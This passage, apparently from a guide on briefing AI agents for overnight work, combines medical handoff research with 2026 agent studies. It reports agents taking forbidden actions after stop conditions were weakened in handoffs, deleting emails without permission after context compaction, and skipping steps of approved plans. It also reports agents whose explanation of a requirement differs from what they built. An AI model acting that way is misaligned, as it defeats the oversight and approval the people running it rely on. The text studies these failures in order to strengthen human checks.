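Core IM also tells senders to check that the receiver can carry out the plan. If the night doctor is to follow up a bleeding patient's blood count, the day team should make sure that the patient has consented to a transfusion, has a blood sample on file for matching and has a working drip. Someone briefing an agent could likewise test, before leaving, that it can write to the folder where it should save its questions. Core IM suggests using the previous night's problems to come up with new plans, and deleting plans for problems that have passed. This advice comes from experienced doctors, not from a trial, but it takes little effort to follow.

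A sender who wants a call in a certain situation should describe that situation. Fierce Healthcare's *Residents, attending docs disagree on when to call for after-hours help* reports a survey that described 34 on-call situations to paediatric residents and their supervisors. In half of them, more supervisors than residents wanted an immediate call, so "Call me if you're worried" leaves the decision to the person who is less likely to call. In San Antonio, interns discussed only 6 percent of clinical calls with a supervisor, although a resident and an attending physician were available all night. Nobody checked whether the interns should have called a supervisor more often. In *Patient handoffs and multi-specialty trainee perspectives across an institution*, a trainee also asked for the handoff to name the person to call.

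### How a requirement turns into advice

An agent can receive a clear rule and pass on a weaker one. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this constraint drift. In their example, an agent repairing login code is told not to delete files outside one folder, but by a later step the rule has become "clean up irrelevant files".

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, measured what happens at a single handoff between agents. Their tasks are invented office requests, such as sending a summary to a vendor before a deadline when the security review has not yet approved it. In the first model call, a reviewer with the full record identifies the problem. A second call writes a handoff. In the third, an executor reads the handoff without seeing the full policy and chooses from a list of actions. The reviewer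 identified the problem correctly in all 1,296 episodes of the main experiment, which used six model configurations. The permissions never changed, so any loss occurred after the review.

Sun and colleagues describe a requirement of this kind with four fields:

- **Stop status:** the summary must not go out yet.
- **Unmet prerequisite:** approval from the security review is missing.
- **Responsible authority:** the people who can give that approval.
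- **Permitted fallback:** what the agent may do meanwhile, in this case request approval.

They then varied the conditions under which the model wrote the handoff. For example, in some a plan or a deadline came first, and in others the model was repeatedly assured that the risk was low. The table shows the main results in percent. A requirement counts as weakened if the handoff turned it into a caveat, postponed it or dropped a part that the executor needed.

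| How the handoff treated the requirement | Requirement weakened | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly | 0 | 0 |
| Left the approval to the next agent | 76.7 | 60.8 |
| Brought in a similar past case or exception | 38.3 | 24.2 |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3 | 29.2 |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4 | 33.3 |
| Summarized it several times | 97.2 | 31.9 |
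| Compressed it but kept its structure | 27.8 | 0 |

Leaving the approval to the next agent did the most damage. It turned a particular person's duty into a check for the executor to make at its discretion. In one example, the handoff presented a note in memory as the authorization and passed on a duty to approve without specifying who held it. The executor could not look up the policy, and it chose the forbidden action in 60.8 percent of episodes.

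Repeated summarizing weakened nearly every requirement but led to about half as many forbidden actions. The experiment doesn't establish why, but a summary with missing details may give the executor less encouragement to proceed than a note that makes approval the executor's responsibility. The comparison is rough because the researchers simulated the chain of summaries within a single response. In a separate test, the rate of forbidden actions rose from zero after one light summary to 54 percent after two ordinary ones and about 80 percent after three or four. The longer chains also put more emphasis on delivery, so the number of summaries may not be the only cause.

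### The words that restored the requirement

Sun and colleagues next took 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, repaired them in different ways and gave each version to two executors. Without repair, the executors chose the forbidden action 85.2 percent of the time and recognised only 6.2 percent of the time that something was blocking it. With all four fields restored, they never chose the forbidden action and recognised the block 99.2 percent of the time.

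The stop label accounted for most of this effect. In a related test that restored one field at a time, the label alone reduced forbidden actions from 81.2 percent to zero. Giving the fallback reduced them to 10.9 percent, naming the authority to 21.9 percent, and stating the unmet prerequisite only to 73.4 percent. A sentence saying that approval is missing may describe an obstacle or a formality, and the executor has to guess which.

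The other fields were of some use without the stop label. When the researchers restored everything except that label, executors chose the forbidden action 7.0 percent of the time, though they recognised the block in only 40.6 percent of runs. Executors were still told which action was forbidden, so this did not test the other three fields alone.

A different remedy left the damaged handoffs as they were and told the executor to check for visible authorization before acting. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2 to 1.6 percent, yet 95.3 percent of the handoffs were still damaged. The executor's caution had made up for the missing requirement, so the final actions alone would not have revealed the damage. If another agent works from the same message without the instruction to check, it may well send the summary. Anyone testing a chain of agents therefore needs to read some of the messages between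 them as well as the results.

The percentages are specific to this experiment. The tasks were synthetic, with a short list of possible actions and no real documents at risk. Under its basic instructions, the executor had to treat the handoff as authoritative, take a fallback when the handoff stated an explicit block, and treat caveats as non-blocking. Those instructions therefore account for part of both the 85.2 percent and the stop label's success. An agent free to use its own judgment might hesitate at "approval is still pending". The researchers also created conditions likely to weaken the requirement, so the results don't show how often it gets weakened in ordinary work.

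Models also differed a great deal. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro in thinking mode did so in 58.3 percent of episodes. The experiment didn't include the strongest current models. For writing a briefing, the contrast between the two wordings is more useful than any single rate. A sender can't be sure how the next reader will treat a caveat like "approval is missing", and "do not send" takes no longer to write.

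### Weak and strong versions

Suppose Maria is the colleague who checks a sample of the merged customer records at 08:00. The table shows a stop condition and an if-then plan for that job, each in a version that an agent could easily misread and a clearer version.

| Type | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop condition | The merges still need a check before they go live. | Do not write to the live database until Maria has approved the sample. Only Maria can approve it. Until then, work in tonight's copy and add every merge to the list for her. |
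| If-then plan | Watch out for family members who share contact details. | If two records match on email and phone but have different dates of birth, do not merge them. Add both record numbers to the file "unsure" and carry on. If the file reaches 200 pairs, stop merging and leave Maria a note, because the matching rule is probably wrong. |

The weak stop condition is accurate, but it doesn't forbid anything. An agent that finishes early could run its own check, conclude that the condition is met and update the live database. The strong version contains the four fields, starting with the prohibition. The sender can also list what does not count as approval, such as last month's approval of a similar job or another agent's note that the sample "looks fine". If the agent may give part of the work to subagents, the briefing should tell it to copy the stop condition word for word, because only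 the handoffs that passed the requirement on directly lost nothing.

The weak if-then plan names a danger but gives the agent nothing to do. The strong one has a trigger the agent can see in the data, a response within its permissions and a point at which that response is no longer enough. The 200 is a guess based on how many such families the sender expects, but even a rough number is better than "too many" because the agent can count to it.

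Instructions should generally put checks before steps that are hard to undo. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that had to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Some cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and then reported that the rebooking had failed, leaving the traveller without a flight. The instruction "If a window seat is available on the next flight, reserve it, and only then cancel the old booking" prevents this.

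Even a well-written stop condition can disappear from an agent's context during a long run. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) points out that after compaction an agent can recover its goal and progress from its files, but not a rule that existed only in its context. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that an agent told not to act without permission deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions after compaction and in none before it. The sender should therefore save the stop conditions in a file and tell the agent to reread it before any step they cover.

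Making the forbidden step impossible is safer still. If the agent's account can't write to the live database, the limit holds even if the agent forgets the rule. Li and colleagues propose a more general version, in which software stores each constraint with its scope and expiry date and checks every critical action against it. The software has to recognise what an action would do, which is easy for a database write but hard for a disclosure of confidential information. Limits that are hard to check this way still need written stop conditions.

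### The cost of too many stops

*Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes two kinds of alerts in hospital software. A soft stop usually only requires the doctor to acknowledge a warning, while a hard stop blocks the order, sometimes until the doctor has taken a step such as consulting a pharmacist. The weak stop conditions in the table work like soft stops, and the strong ones like hard stops.

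Both kinds have costs. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites a finding that clinicians override between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts, many of which they consider irrelevant. It also describes an alert, close to a hard stop, that caused clinically important delays in treatment. An agent doesn't get tired of warnings, but the person who answers its requests gets tired of answering them. If Maria finds 60 requests for approval at 08:00, she may approve the last 50 without reading them.

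A stop is worthwhile if the expected loss from going ahead exceeds the cost of waiting:

*p* × *L* > *W*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, and *W* is the loss from stopping. Suppose the agent finds 40 pairs of records with the same contact details but different dates of birth. Even if only one merge in ten would be wrong, and undoing it took two working days (16 hours), each merge has an expected loss of 0.1 × 16 = 1.6 hours. Setting a pair aside takes Maria perhaps two minutes, so that stop is clearly worth having. Halting the whole job at the first such pair would prevent the same mistakes but leave thousands of harmless merges undone in the morning. Most stop conditions should therefore block one action and let the rest of the work continue.

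*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which an agent can carry on with other tasks while one action awaits approval. Once a person approves the action, the system resumes it with exactly the details they approved. This saves little time if everything else depends on the pending action, so a sender who can choose the order of the work should put steps that need approval last.

The sender should write down the few stops that matter most and leave the rest to the agent's judgment, because agents are not yet reliable at deciding when to hold back. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two versions of each task differed by a single change, such as a missing detail or a conflict between two records, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled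 both versions correctly in 59.5 percent of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50 percent. Newer models may do better, but models that were better at carrying out tasks were not reliably better at stopping when they should.

### When no plan fits and nobody answers

The Yale doctors estimated that the day team could not have foreseen 55 of the 119 events. An AI agent's briefing will also miss situations that nobody foresaw, so it needs a general instruction for anything the plans don't cover.

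*Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends different responses to different kinds of doubt. If details are missing, as in "give Sarah a bonus" when there are two Sarahs and no amount is given, the agent should ask for exactly those details and say what it will do once it has them. If it can't tell whether an action succeeded, it should make one clear check and then either proceed or refer the matter to a person. Without that limit, an agent working overnight could spend hours retrying. If an action needs approval, the request should describe the action and what it will change. For example, the agent should ask Maria "May I merge records 4410 and 7302, which have different dates of birth?" rather than "Is it all right to continue?", so that she knows what she is being asked to approve.

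These responses depend on somebody eventually replying. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for teams of people and agents, lets an agent ask a question with possible answers and a default that applies if nobody replies within a certain time. In its example, a customer with two active orders mentions cancelling only one. The proposal reports no trial, but the approach suits overnight work because the agent doesn't have to wait until morning for every answer.

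However, the default must be safe. For the two orders, a sensible default would be to cancel neither, since the customer can still cancel in the morning but may not be able to get a cancelled order back. An action under a stop condition must stay forbidden by default. If an hour of silence counted as approval, the condition would give no protection while Maria was asleep.

Waiting can also be unsafe. A bleeding patient can't wait for the day team, and an agent watching a server may have to choose between restarting it and letting it fail. If delay could do serious harm, the sender should either name someone who will answer at night or authorise one limited emergency step in advance, such as "If the disk is more than 95 percent full, delete files in the temporary folder and nothing else." If neither is possible, the job probably shouldn't run unattended.

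The customer records have no such urgency, so the general instruction can be cautious: "If these instructions don't cover something, look once for the answer in the project documents. If you don't find it, leave the affected records unchanged, write down the question and go on with the others. Do not take any step we can't undo in the morning. If all the remaining work depends on the answer, stop and say so at the top of your report."

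## Checking understanding before the work starts

Plans and limits only help if the agent has understood them. The best time to check is before the sender leaves, when a correction takes a minute and no work depends on the mistake yet. Clinicians check a handoff through read-back, synthesis and questions, each of which catches a different kind of error.

### Which errors each check can catch

The table uses the earlier example of the 71-year-old man with pneumonia and heart failure. In each row, the night doctor says something that reveals a problem with the handoff.

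| Check | What the night doctor says | What the day doctor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Read-back | "Give potassium if it's below 4.5." | He misheard the limit, which is 3.5. |
| Synthesis by receiver | "So the infection is the main problem, and if his blood pressure drops I'll give him plenty of fluid." | He heard every word but missed what the heart failure means for the plan. |
| Question | "Would he want intensive care?" | The handoff left something out. |

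Each check also misses some errors. If the day doctor says 3.5 but means 3.0, an accurate read-back repeats the mistake, although hearing it gives the day doctor another chance to notice. A synthesis exposes a misunderstanding only if the misunderstanding affects what the receiver chooses to mention. A question can fill a gap only if the receiver notices it, so a danger that neither doctor has thought of will go unmentioned.

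*Listening and question asking behaviors in resident and nurse handoffs*, which analyses recordings of 149 resident and 126 nurse handoffs, sorts receivers' questions into patient status, coordination of care, clinical reasoning, and framing and alignment. A receiver might ask for a fact, such as "What was his last potassium?", or about the reasoning, such as "Why isn't he getting more fluid?" The answer to a question about reasoning may also correct a misunderstanding that the receiver didn't know he had.

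### What read-back costs and how often it happens

In *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004), laboratories at three healthcare organisations reported critical test results by phone and asked whoever took the call to repeat the message. Read-back exposed and corrected 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5 percent). Physicians had the highest error rate, with 6 errors in 95 calls.

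Asking for the read-back and listening to it took an average of 12.8 seconds per call. Over 822 calls, that adds up to just under three hours, or about six minutes for each error caught. Acting on the wrong potassium level could easily waste more than six minutes, so the check seems worth the time. However, the study did not follow the patients, and doctors might have caught some of the errors anyway when they looked up the results.

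The time spent on read-back per error also depends on how common errors are. If only one call in 300 contained an error, the same 12.8 seconds per call would add up to 64 minutes per error. Read-back therefore suits short items that are easy to mishear and dangerous to get wrong, such as doses, names and test results. Reading back an entire handoff would take much longer and mostly repeat things both doctors had right.

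Staff seem to like read-backs more than they practise them. Prabhakar, Cooper and colleagues (2012), in *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery*, surveyed 92 surgical and anaesthesia staff at a hospital in Denver. Of these, 84 percent agreed that read-backs would significantly reduce communication errors, but 62 percent named lack of time as a barrier. About two thirds thought the surgical staff already used read-backs appropriately, although the hospital used them only for critical test results.

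Observers of 48 handoffs between hospitalists heard a read-back in only 17 percent. Of the 77 residents surveyed in *Patient handoffs among general surgery residents in Saudi Arabia*, 38 said they used read-back always or most of the time. The two groups work in different settings, but doctors may well overestimate how often they use it.

A correct read-back doesn't guarantee a correct action either. Prabhakar and colleagues list errors that persist in aviation, where read-back has been routine for decades. Sometimes a pilot repeats an instruction wrongly and the controller doesn't notice, and sometimes the pilot repeats it correctly and then does something else.

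### Whether synthesis works better

In I-PASS, the receiver summarizes the handoff in their own words, because a person can repeat a sentence without understanding it. The reasoning is sensible, but no study appears to have tested synthesis by receiver apart from the rest of I-PASS, so its separate effect is unknown.

Some evidence suggests that an opportunity to ask questions is not enough. In *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents*, chief residents observed 38 paediatric handoffs that used the I-PASS format and let the receiver ask questions. The sender still passed on incorrect information in 10 of them, and 12 lacked contingency planning.

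*Medical handovers*, an analysis of how doctors talk during handoffs, suggests one reason. The incoming doctor says little early on and becomes more active when the conversation reaches the tasks. Questions come at the very end, often after the outgoing doctor has asked whether everything is clear, and by then it is easy to just say yes. A synthesis at least requires the receiver to say something that could be wrong.

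### Why an agent's restatement is weaker evidence

A night doctor who summarizes a patient's case must rely on what he took in, so a good summary is some evidence that he listened and understood. An agent has the whole briefing in its context window, so it can repeat every name and number without having worked out what they mean for the job. It also can't mishear the briefing, as a doctor might on a bad phone line. A read-back from an agent is therefore useful for little more than confirming that it received the right briefing and could open the attached files.

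A paraphrase is more convincing than it should be. Suppose the sender asks an agent to merge duplicate customer records but forgets to include the matching rule. The agent replies, "I will identify customers who appear more than once and combine their records, preserving all relevant information." This reply would be equally accurate whether the agent planned to match on email and phone or on name and address. The sender knows the right rule and reads it into the reply, much as the Chicago interns overestimated what they had conveyed.

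A useful check needs a question that the agent would answer differently if it had misunderstood the briefing. For example, the sender could ask, "Would you merge the records of a father and son who have the same name and address but different email addresses?" If the agent says yes, the sender knows that the matching rule is missing or unclear.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing this kind of check. The researchers built 100 tasks from real software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, and gave the agent an incomplete request. The agent first questioned a simulated client, a language model that knew the full requirements. The researchers then copied everything the agent had learned into two separate runs, one where it wrote the software and one where it answered questions about what the software should do. Each of the 512 questions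 had its own software tests, so the researchers could compare what an agent explained with what it built.

They tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. When an agent had explained a requirement correctly, its software passed the matching tests 86 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the model. When the explanation was wrong, it passed only 34 to 68 percent of the time.

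A right answer is less reassuring, especially from a strong model. GPT-6 Astra's software failed the tests for 57 of the 512 requirements, and Astra had explained 39 of those 57 correctly. A sender who relied on its answers would have missed about two thirds of the failures. For GLM-5.3 Flash, whose finished software scored lowest, they would have missed about one third. This suggests that as models improve, a larger share of their failures happen after they have understood the requirement, and only checks on the finished work can find those failures.

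In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that the software should report an error when it received malformed data, but the code it wrote turned one kind of malformed data into an empty list and continued without reporting an error. Similarly, a pilot can read back the right altitude and then fly at another.

A sender who has forgotten a rule also won't think to ask about it. Li and colleagues wrote their questions from the full requirements, but the father-and-son question works because somebody remembers what went wrong in May.

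Li and colleagues kept the two runs apart because a question can reveal a requirement. To test whether the briefing is clear, it is best to question a second copy of the agent that has read only the briefing. The sender can also use the questions to improve tonight's run by asking them of the agent that will do the work, since a question about a father and son also warns it to be careful with families.

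### Better questions than "Do you understand?"

Many senders ask for a plan, but agents' planning tends to be least thorough on the points the sender has most reason to check. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared the planning of three coding agents with a reference list of what they should have settled before writing code. Claude Code covered 79.7 percent of the points about where to make the change, 64.5 percent about how to make it, and 41.6 percent about constraints and validation. Codex and OpenCode scored lower, but the three categories ranked in the same order. A plan can therefore name all the right files but omit an important constraint.

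Asking for the missing parts directly is safer. The table lists four requests a sender could add to the customer-records briefing and, for each, an answer that should make the sender stop and correct something.

| Request | Worrying answer | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| List the assumptions that would change the result if they were false. | "Each email address belongs to one person." | Some families share an address. |
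| Name the first step we couldn't undo in the morning. | "Writing the merged records to the live database at about 02:00." | The agent should never get that far without Maria's approval. |
| State what must stop you, and who can let you continue. | "I will review a sample before going live." | The agent has taken over Maria's job. |
| Say what you would do with these three pairs of records, and why. | "Merge all three." | One pair is a father and son. |

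The last request has the best evidence because it resembles the questions in *SWE-Clar*. Listing assumptions has been partly tested. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) gave 16 developers a planning tool that displays the agent's assumptions and the evidence for each. The developers felt better able to judge the assumptions than with an ordinary plan (3.8 against 3.1 on a five-point scale). But the tool also changed how they read and commented on plans, so the list may not account for all of the improvement.

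No one seems to have tested whether asking for the first irreversible step prevents mistakes. The experiments on weakened requirements showed that agents obey an explicit stop condition, but not that they can find the stop conditions in a briefing and repeat them. Both requests still seem worth making, because each takes one sentence and the answers are easy to check against the briefing.

The agent's own questions can also be useful if the answers would change the result. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that selects questions by generating programs under different answers to each one and running them to see whether they behave differently. With a limit of five questions, it balanced asking necessary questions and avoiding needless ones better than methods that let the model decide, on all four models tested. A sender can borrow the idea by writing, "For each question, tell me how the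 merged records would differ depending on my answer," and can postpone any question that would make no difference.

### When an answer comes too late

An agent that asks a question at 03:00 may get an answer at 08:00, after it has done most of the work based on a guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information helps when it arrives late. The experiment used 84 incomplete tasks that Pu and colleagues had made by deleting facts from briefings. In some runs the agent had the full briefing, and in others it never got the missing fact. In the rest, a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format" arrived after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the number of actions the agent normally needed. The agents couldn't ask questions. The experiment covered four models and 6,048 runs in total.

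Gulati and colleagues start from a simple model of why late information loses value:

value at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*)

Here *C* is the share of the agent's actions up to time *t* that depended on the missing fact. Suppose knowing the goal from the start would raise the success rate from 0.40 to 0.80, so its value is 0.40. If 9 of the agent's first 12 actions depended on a guessed goal, *C* is 9/12 = 0.75, and learning the right goal now can raise the success rate by at most 0.40 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.10.

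This is only a rule of thumb. It assumes that the agent can't undo its actions, which is true of a sent email but not of a draft. It also ignores how much of the job remains. If an agent has taken only one action and that action depended on the goal, *C* is already 1, so under the formula the right goal has no value, even though nearly all the work is still ahead. The formula is useful for predicting that a missing goal does damage sooner than a missing input. Nearly every action depends on the goal, but only some depend on a particular file.

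The table shows how often an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. The MCP-Atlas tasks are short, and the SWE-Bench Pro tasks are software repairs.

| Missing fact | Full briefing | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
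| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, supplying a missing goal 10 percent of the way through the run worked almost as well as a full briefing. By 30 percent most of the benefit had gone, and at 70 percent the information made no difference. Gulati and colleagues conclude that missing inputs stay useful until about halfway. The results are consistent with this, but the gain at 30 and 50 percent is only 0.03, or about one of the 28 combinations of task and model, so it is much less clear than the benefit at 10 percent.

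In software repair, by contrast, a goal, input or constraint helped whenever it arrived, even 90 percent of the way through the run. A constraint that arrived that late still gave a success rate of 0.68, compared with 0.56 when it never arrived. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which says that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. The body of the paper reports only one clear case where late information was worse than none, for inputs on MCP-Atlas, and even there the difference amounts to about two combinations.

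One likely reason for the difference is that an agent can rewrite its earlier code, while many of the MCP-Atlas tasks end after about ten actions. Each row of the table covers only 18 to 31 combinations, and several late results are out of order by chance. On the third benchmark, a simulated software company, agents succeeded so rarely, even with a full briefing, that the results don't show much about timing. The models are also about a year old. So the exact percentages won't carry over to another job, but early information was at least as good as late information in nearly every comparison.

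Delay also wastes work even when the agent eventually succeeds. In the simulated company, Gulati and colleagues counted the actions the agent took before the message that had no counterpart in a run with the full briefing. There were none when the message came 10 percent of the way through the run, but they made up 22 percent of the actions when it came at 90 percent. Some of them may have taught the agent something useful, so 22 percent is an upper estimate of the wasted work.

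*SWE-Clar* includes a related experiment with newer models. Two of them, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, did the same 100 tasks under different rules about when they could ask questions. The figures are the percentages of tasks on which the software passed every test.

| When the agent could ask the client | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 | 5 |
| Only before coding | 49 | 39 |
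| Throughout the work | 26 | 13 |
| No need to ask, because it had the full requirements | 75 | 71 |

Surprisingly, agents did worse when they could ask at any time. Li and colleagues suggest that these agents mixed up old assumptions with new answers. The agents also gave worse answers to the questions about the requirements, which supports this explanation. But asking throughout was still better than never asking, which agrees with the results for software repair. Late answers usually help, though less than early ones.

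For the customer records, it is probably best to let the agent investigate before it asks questions. It could spend the first 15 minutes reading the database and the project documents without changing anything, then send its questions while the sender is still at work. The agents in *SWE-Clar* that asked questions only before coding worked in this order. If the sender can't wait, the remaining questions need safe defaults.

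### How often agents ask

All of this depends on the agent asking, and many don't. Gulati and colleagues ran another 300 sessions on incomplete tasks in which the agents could question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 percent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43 percent of the way through the run and Claude's came halfway through, which is late for a question about the goal.

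The instructions for these sessions did prompt the agent to ask, warning that the task might lack critical information. GPT-5.2 asked in half its sessions, which does not seem excessive when every task had something missing, although Gulati and colleagues describe it as asking too much. It succeeded in 3 percent of its sessions, while Claude, which asked less, succeeded in 11 percent. The gap may be due to the quality of the questions or to other differences between the models.

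Newer models don't reliably ask for clarification either. In the *AM-Bench* experiment, Huang and colleagues also counted how often agents asked when a briefing was vague or incomplete. They ran the same five models in four harnesses (the software around the model). The rate was between 8.5 and 10.7 percent in three harnesses and 26.6 percent in the fourth, NullClaw. It varied more between harnesses than between models, so a sender whose agent never asks may get more questions by changing the harness.

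Telling an agent to ask questions helps, but the agent may stop asking too soon. The agents in *SWE-Clar* were explicitly told to clarify the requirements and could ask any number of questions. They still stopped after fully learning only 34 to 54 percent of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes a simple sorting task in which an agent went ahead without the sorting rule. It never asked for the rule, and it chose a different box from the one it chose with full instructions.

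An agent's silence is poor evidence that the briefing is complete. "Ask if anything is unclear" leaves the agent to decide what is unclear, and it may not see the gap. A sender can instead require an answer under each heading, for example "For the goal, the data to use and what is off limits, write one question each or quote the sentence in the briefing that settles the matter." This suggestion is untested, but it makes the agent look for constraints, which agents rarely ask about on their own.

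### When approval becomes a habit

Every check so far produces something for the sender to read, and the sender may not read it properly. Before building their tool, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners about how they review agents' plans. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or simply letting them through. One spent under five minutes on a plan but read every line of the finished code. Another read at most one page of a plan before accepting it.

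Five of the ten practitioners had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the work later or expected to inspect the result. This makes sense if the agent will finish in ten minutes, but is riskier if it will build on the plan all night. One practitioner reported that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. Another had confirmed so many requests that the response became automatic: "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

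Closer reading would not have solved every problem. One practitioner described a plan that depended on a connection the company's network did not allow. The restriction was documented deep in another team's wiki, and nothing in the plan showed that the agent hadn't looked there. A sample of ten people from the researchers' own professional networks is too limited to establish how common these problems are, but doctors who override most of their drug alerts have developed much the same habit.

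Felder and colleagues then tested whether a better layout would help. Each of the 16 developers planned one new feature with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and another with the new tool. The tool separates assumptions, decisions and tests from the technical detail, and lets the developer comment on each one. Developers spent an average of 18 minutes reviewing and revising the plan with the tool, compared with 8 in the ordinary mode. They asked for tests or other evidence 20 times with the tool and 6 times without it.

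They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan unattended (3.9 against 3.4 on a five-point scale), but they did no better on a three-question quiz about the plan and the code. The layout may have raised their confidence more than their understanding, although such a short quiz with 16 people could easily miss a modest improvement.

Agents then carried out all 32 plans, and every result passed the tests for the required features, but agents did not always follow what the developers had added during their review. They followed 31 of 33 additions in the tool's plans and 11 of 18 in the ordinary ones. The two sets of additions were not alike, so these figures don't prove that the tool made agents more likely to follow additions. An agent may still skip part of a plan after someone has approved it. In one ordinary plan, a developer had asked for the finished work to be compared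 with every requirement, and the agent never did this, although the step was in the plan the developer accepted.

For the customer records, the sender could ask the agent for the four answers in the earlier table instead of a forty-step plan. To avoid approving the answers without checking them, the sender can write down the right decision for each of the three pairs of records before reading what the agent would do. Nobody has tested whether this keeps approval from becoming routine, but it takes about a minute, and a sender who has just written "do not merge" will probably notice if the agent has written "merge".

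## Passing work between sessions and taking it back

A long run can pass through several sessions, so the agent that receives the briefing may not be the one that finishes the job. In the morning, the work returns to a person. Each of these handoffs can lose information, so it may seem safest to have as few as possible.

### Whether handoffs themselves do harm

The American internist Doug Fullington, in *Whoever Holds the Context Writes the Note* (2026), recalls a 1994 study of 3,146 hospital admissions in which patients under a covering doctor had six times the odds of a potentially preventable adverse event. But covering doctors mostly work at night and at weekends, when fewer staff are around, so the handoff may not be the cause. Surgery allows a closer comparison, because an anaesthetist can stay to the end of an operation or hand over to a colleague partway through.

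A study of 313,066 major operations in Ontario counted a handover whenever a second anaesthetist billed for taking over the case permanently. According to IHPI (2018), a health policy institute at the University of Michigan, 44 percent of patients with a handover died, returned to hospital or had a major complication within 30 days, compared with 29 percent of patients without one. Adjusting for differences between the two groups halved the gap to about 7 percentage points, or one extra bad outcome for every 15 handovers.

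The groups were very different to begin with. Operations with a handover lasted 321 minutes on average, and 42 percent were urgent. Those without one lasted 199 minutes on average, and 28 percent were urgent. An operation that goes badly takes longer and is more likely to outlast the anaesthetist's shift, so a handover can be a sign that something has already gone wrong.

Adjustment made an even larger difference at the Cleveland Clinic. In *Intraoperative Transitions of Anesthesia Care*, which covers 138,932 patients, the rate of death or major complications rose from 8.8 percent with no handover to 21.2 percent with four or more. After adjustment, each handover raised the odds by only 8 percent. Four handovers would multiply the odds by 1.08⁴ ≈ 1.36 and raise a risk of 8.8 percent to about 11.6 percent, so adjustment removes more than three quarters of the original rise.

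Other studies disagree about whether anesthesia handovers are linked to worse outcomes. *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality Among Adults* found a higher risk of death after a handover among 102,156 heart surgery patients in Ontario. *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications* (O'Reilly-Shah, Melanson and colleagues, 2019) found no significant difference across 12,111 operations.

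Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, reviewed 14 studies with more than a million patients. Across the eight that measured deaths and complications together, they report what they describe as an adjusted 44 percent higher risk with a handover. However, most of the adjusted ratios they list for these studies lie between about 0.9 and 1.25, and the only main result as high as 1.44 comes from the smallest study, with 927 patients. An average of these results could not be 1.44, so the pooled figure probably reflects raw rates. Zou and colleagues also advise caution about concluding that handovers cause the harm.

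HandiCAP, the only randomised trial among the 14 studies, assigned 1,817 seriously ill patients at 12 German centres either to have a handover between anaesthetists during major surgery or to keep the same one throughout. About 30 percent of patients with a handover died, were readmitted or had a serious complication, compared with 33 percent of those without, a difference that could easily be chance.

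| | Ontario study | HandiCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Who had a handover | Patients whose anaesthetist left for good (1.9 percent) | Half the patients, chosen at random |
| Who stayed with the case | Usually no other anaesthetist | A supervising anaesthetist, responsible for three or four operating rooms |
| Time of surgery | Any | No nights or weekends |
| Bad outcomes with a handover, in percentage points | 6.8 more (95 percent interval 4.5 to 9.1 more) | 2.5 fewer (6.8 fewer to 1.9 more) |

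The two intervals don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Part of the harm in the Ontario study probably came from the kind of operation that tends to involve a handover. But the German handovers may also have been safer. In a talk summarized by Rethinking Clinical Trials, the investigator Melanie Meersch-Dini said the researchers told anaesthetists what information to pass on, though not how. She also left open whether handovers do harm at night, when staff are more tired.

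HandiCAP is the best evidence that a handoff doesn't have to cause harm, but it applies to planned daytime handoffs with a supervisor who stays on. An agent's handoff at 03:00 has none of these advantages unless the sender arranges something similar.

### Continuing a session or starting afresh

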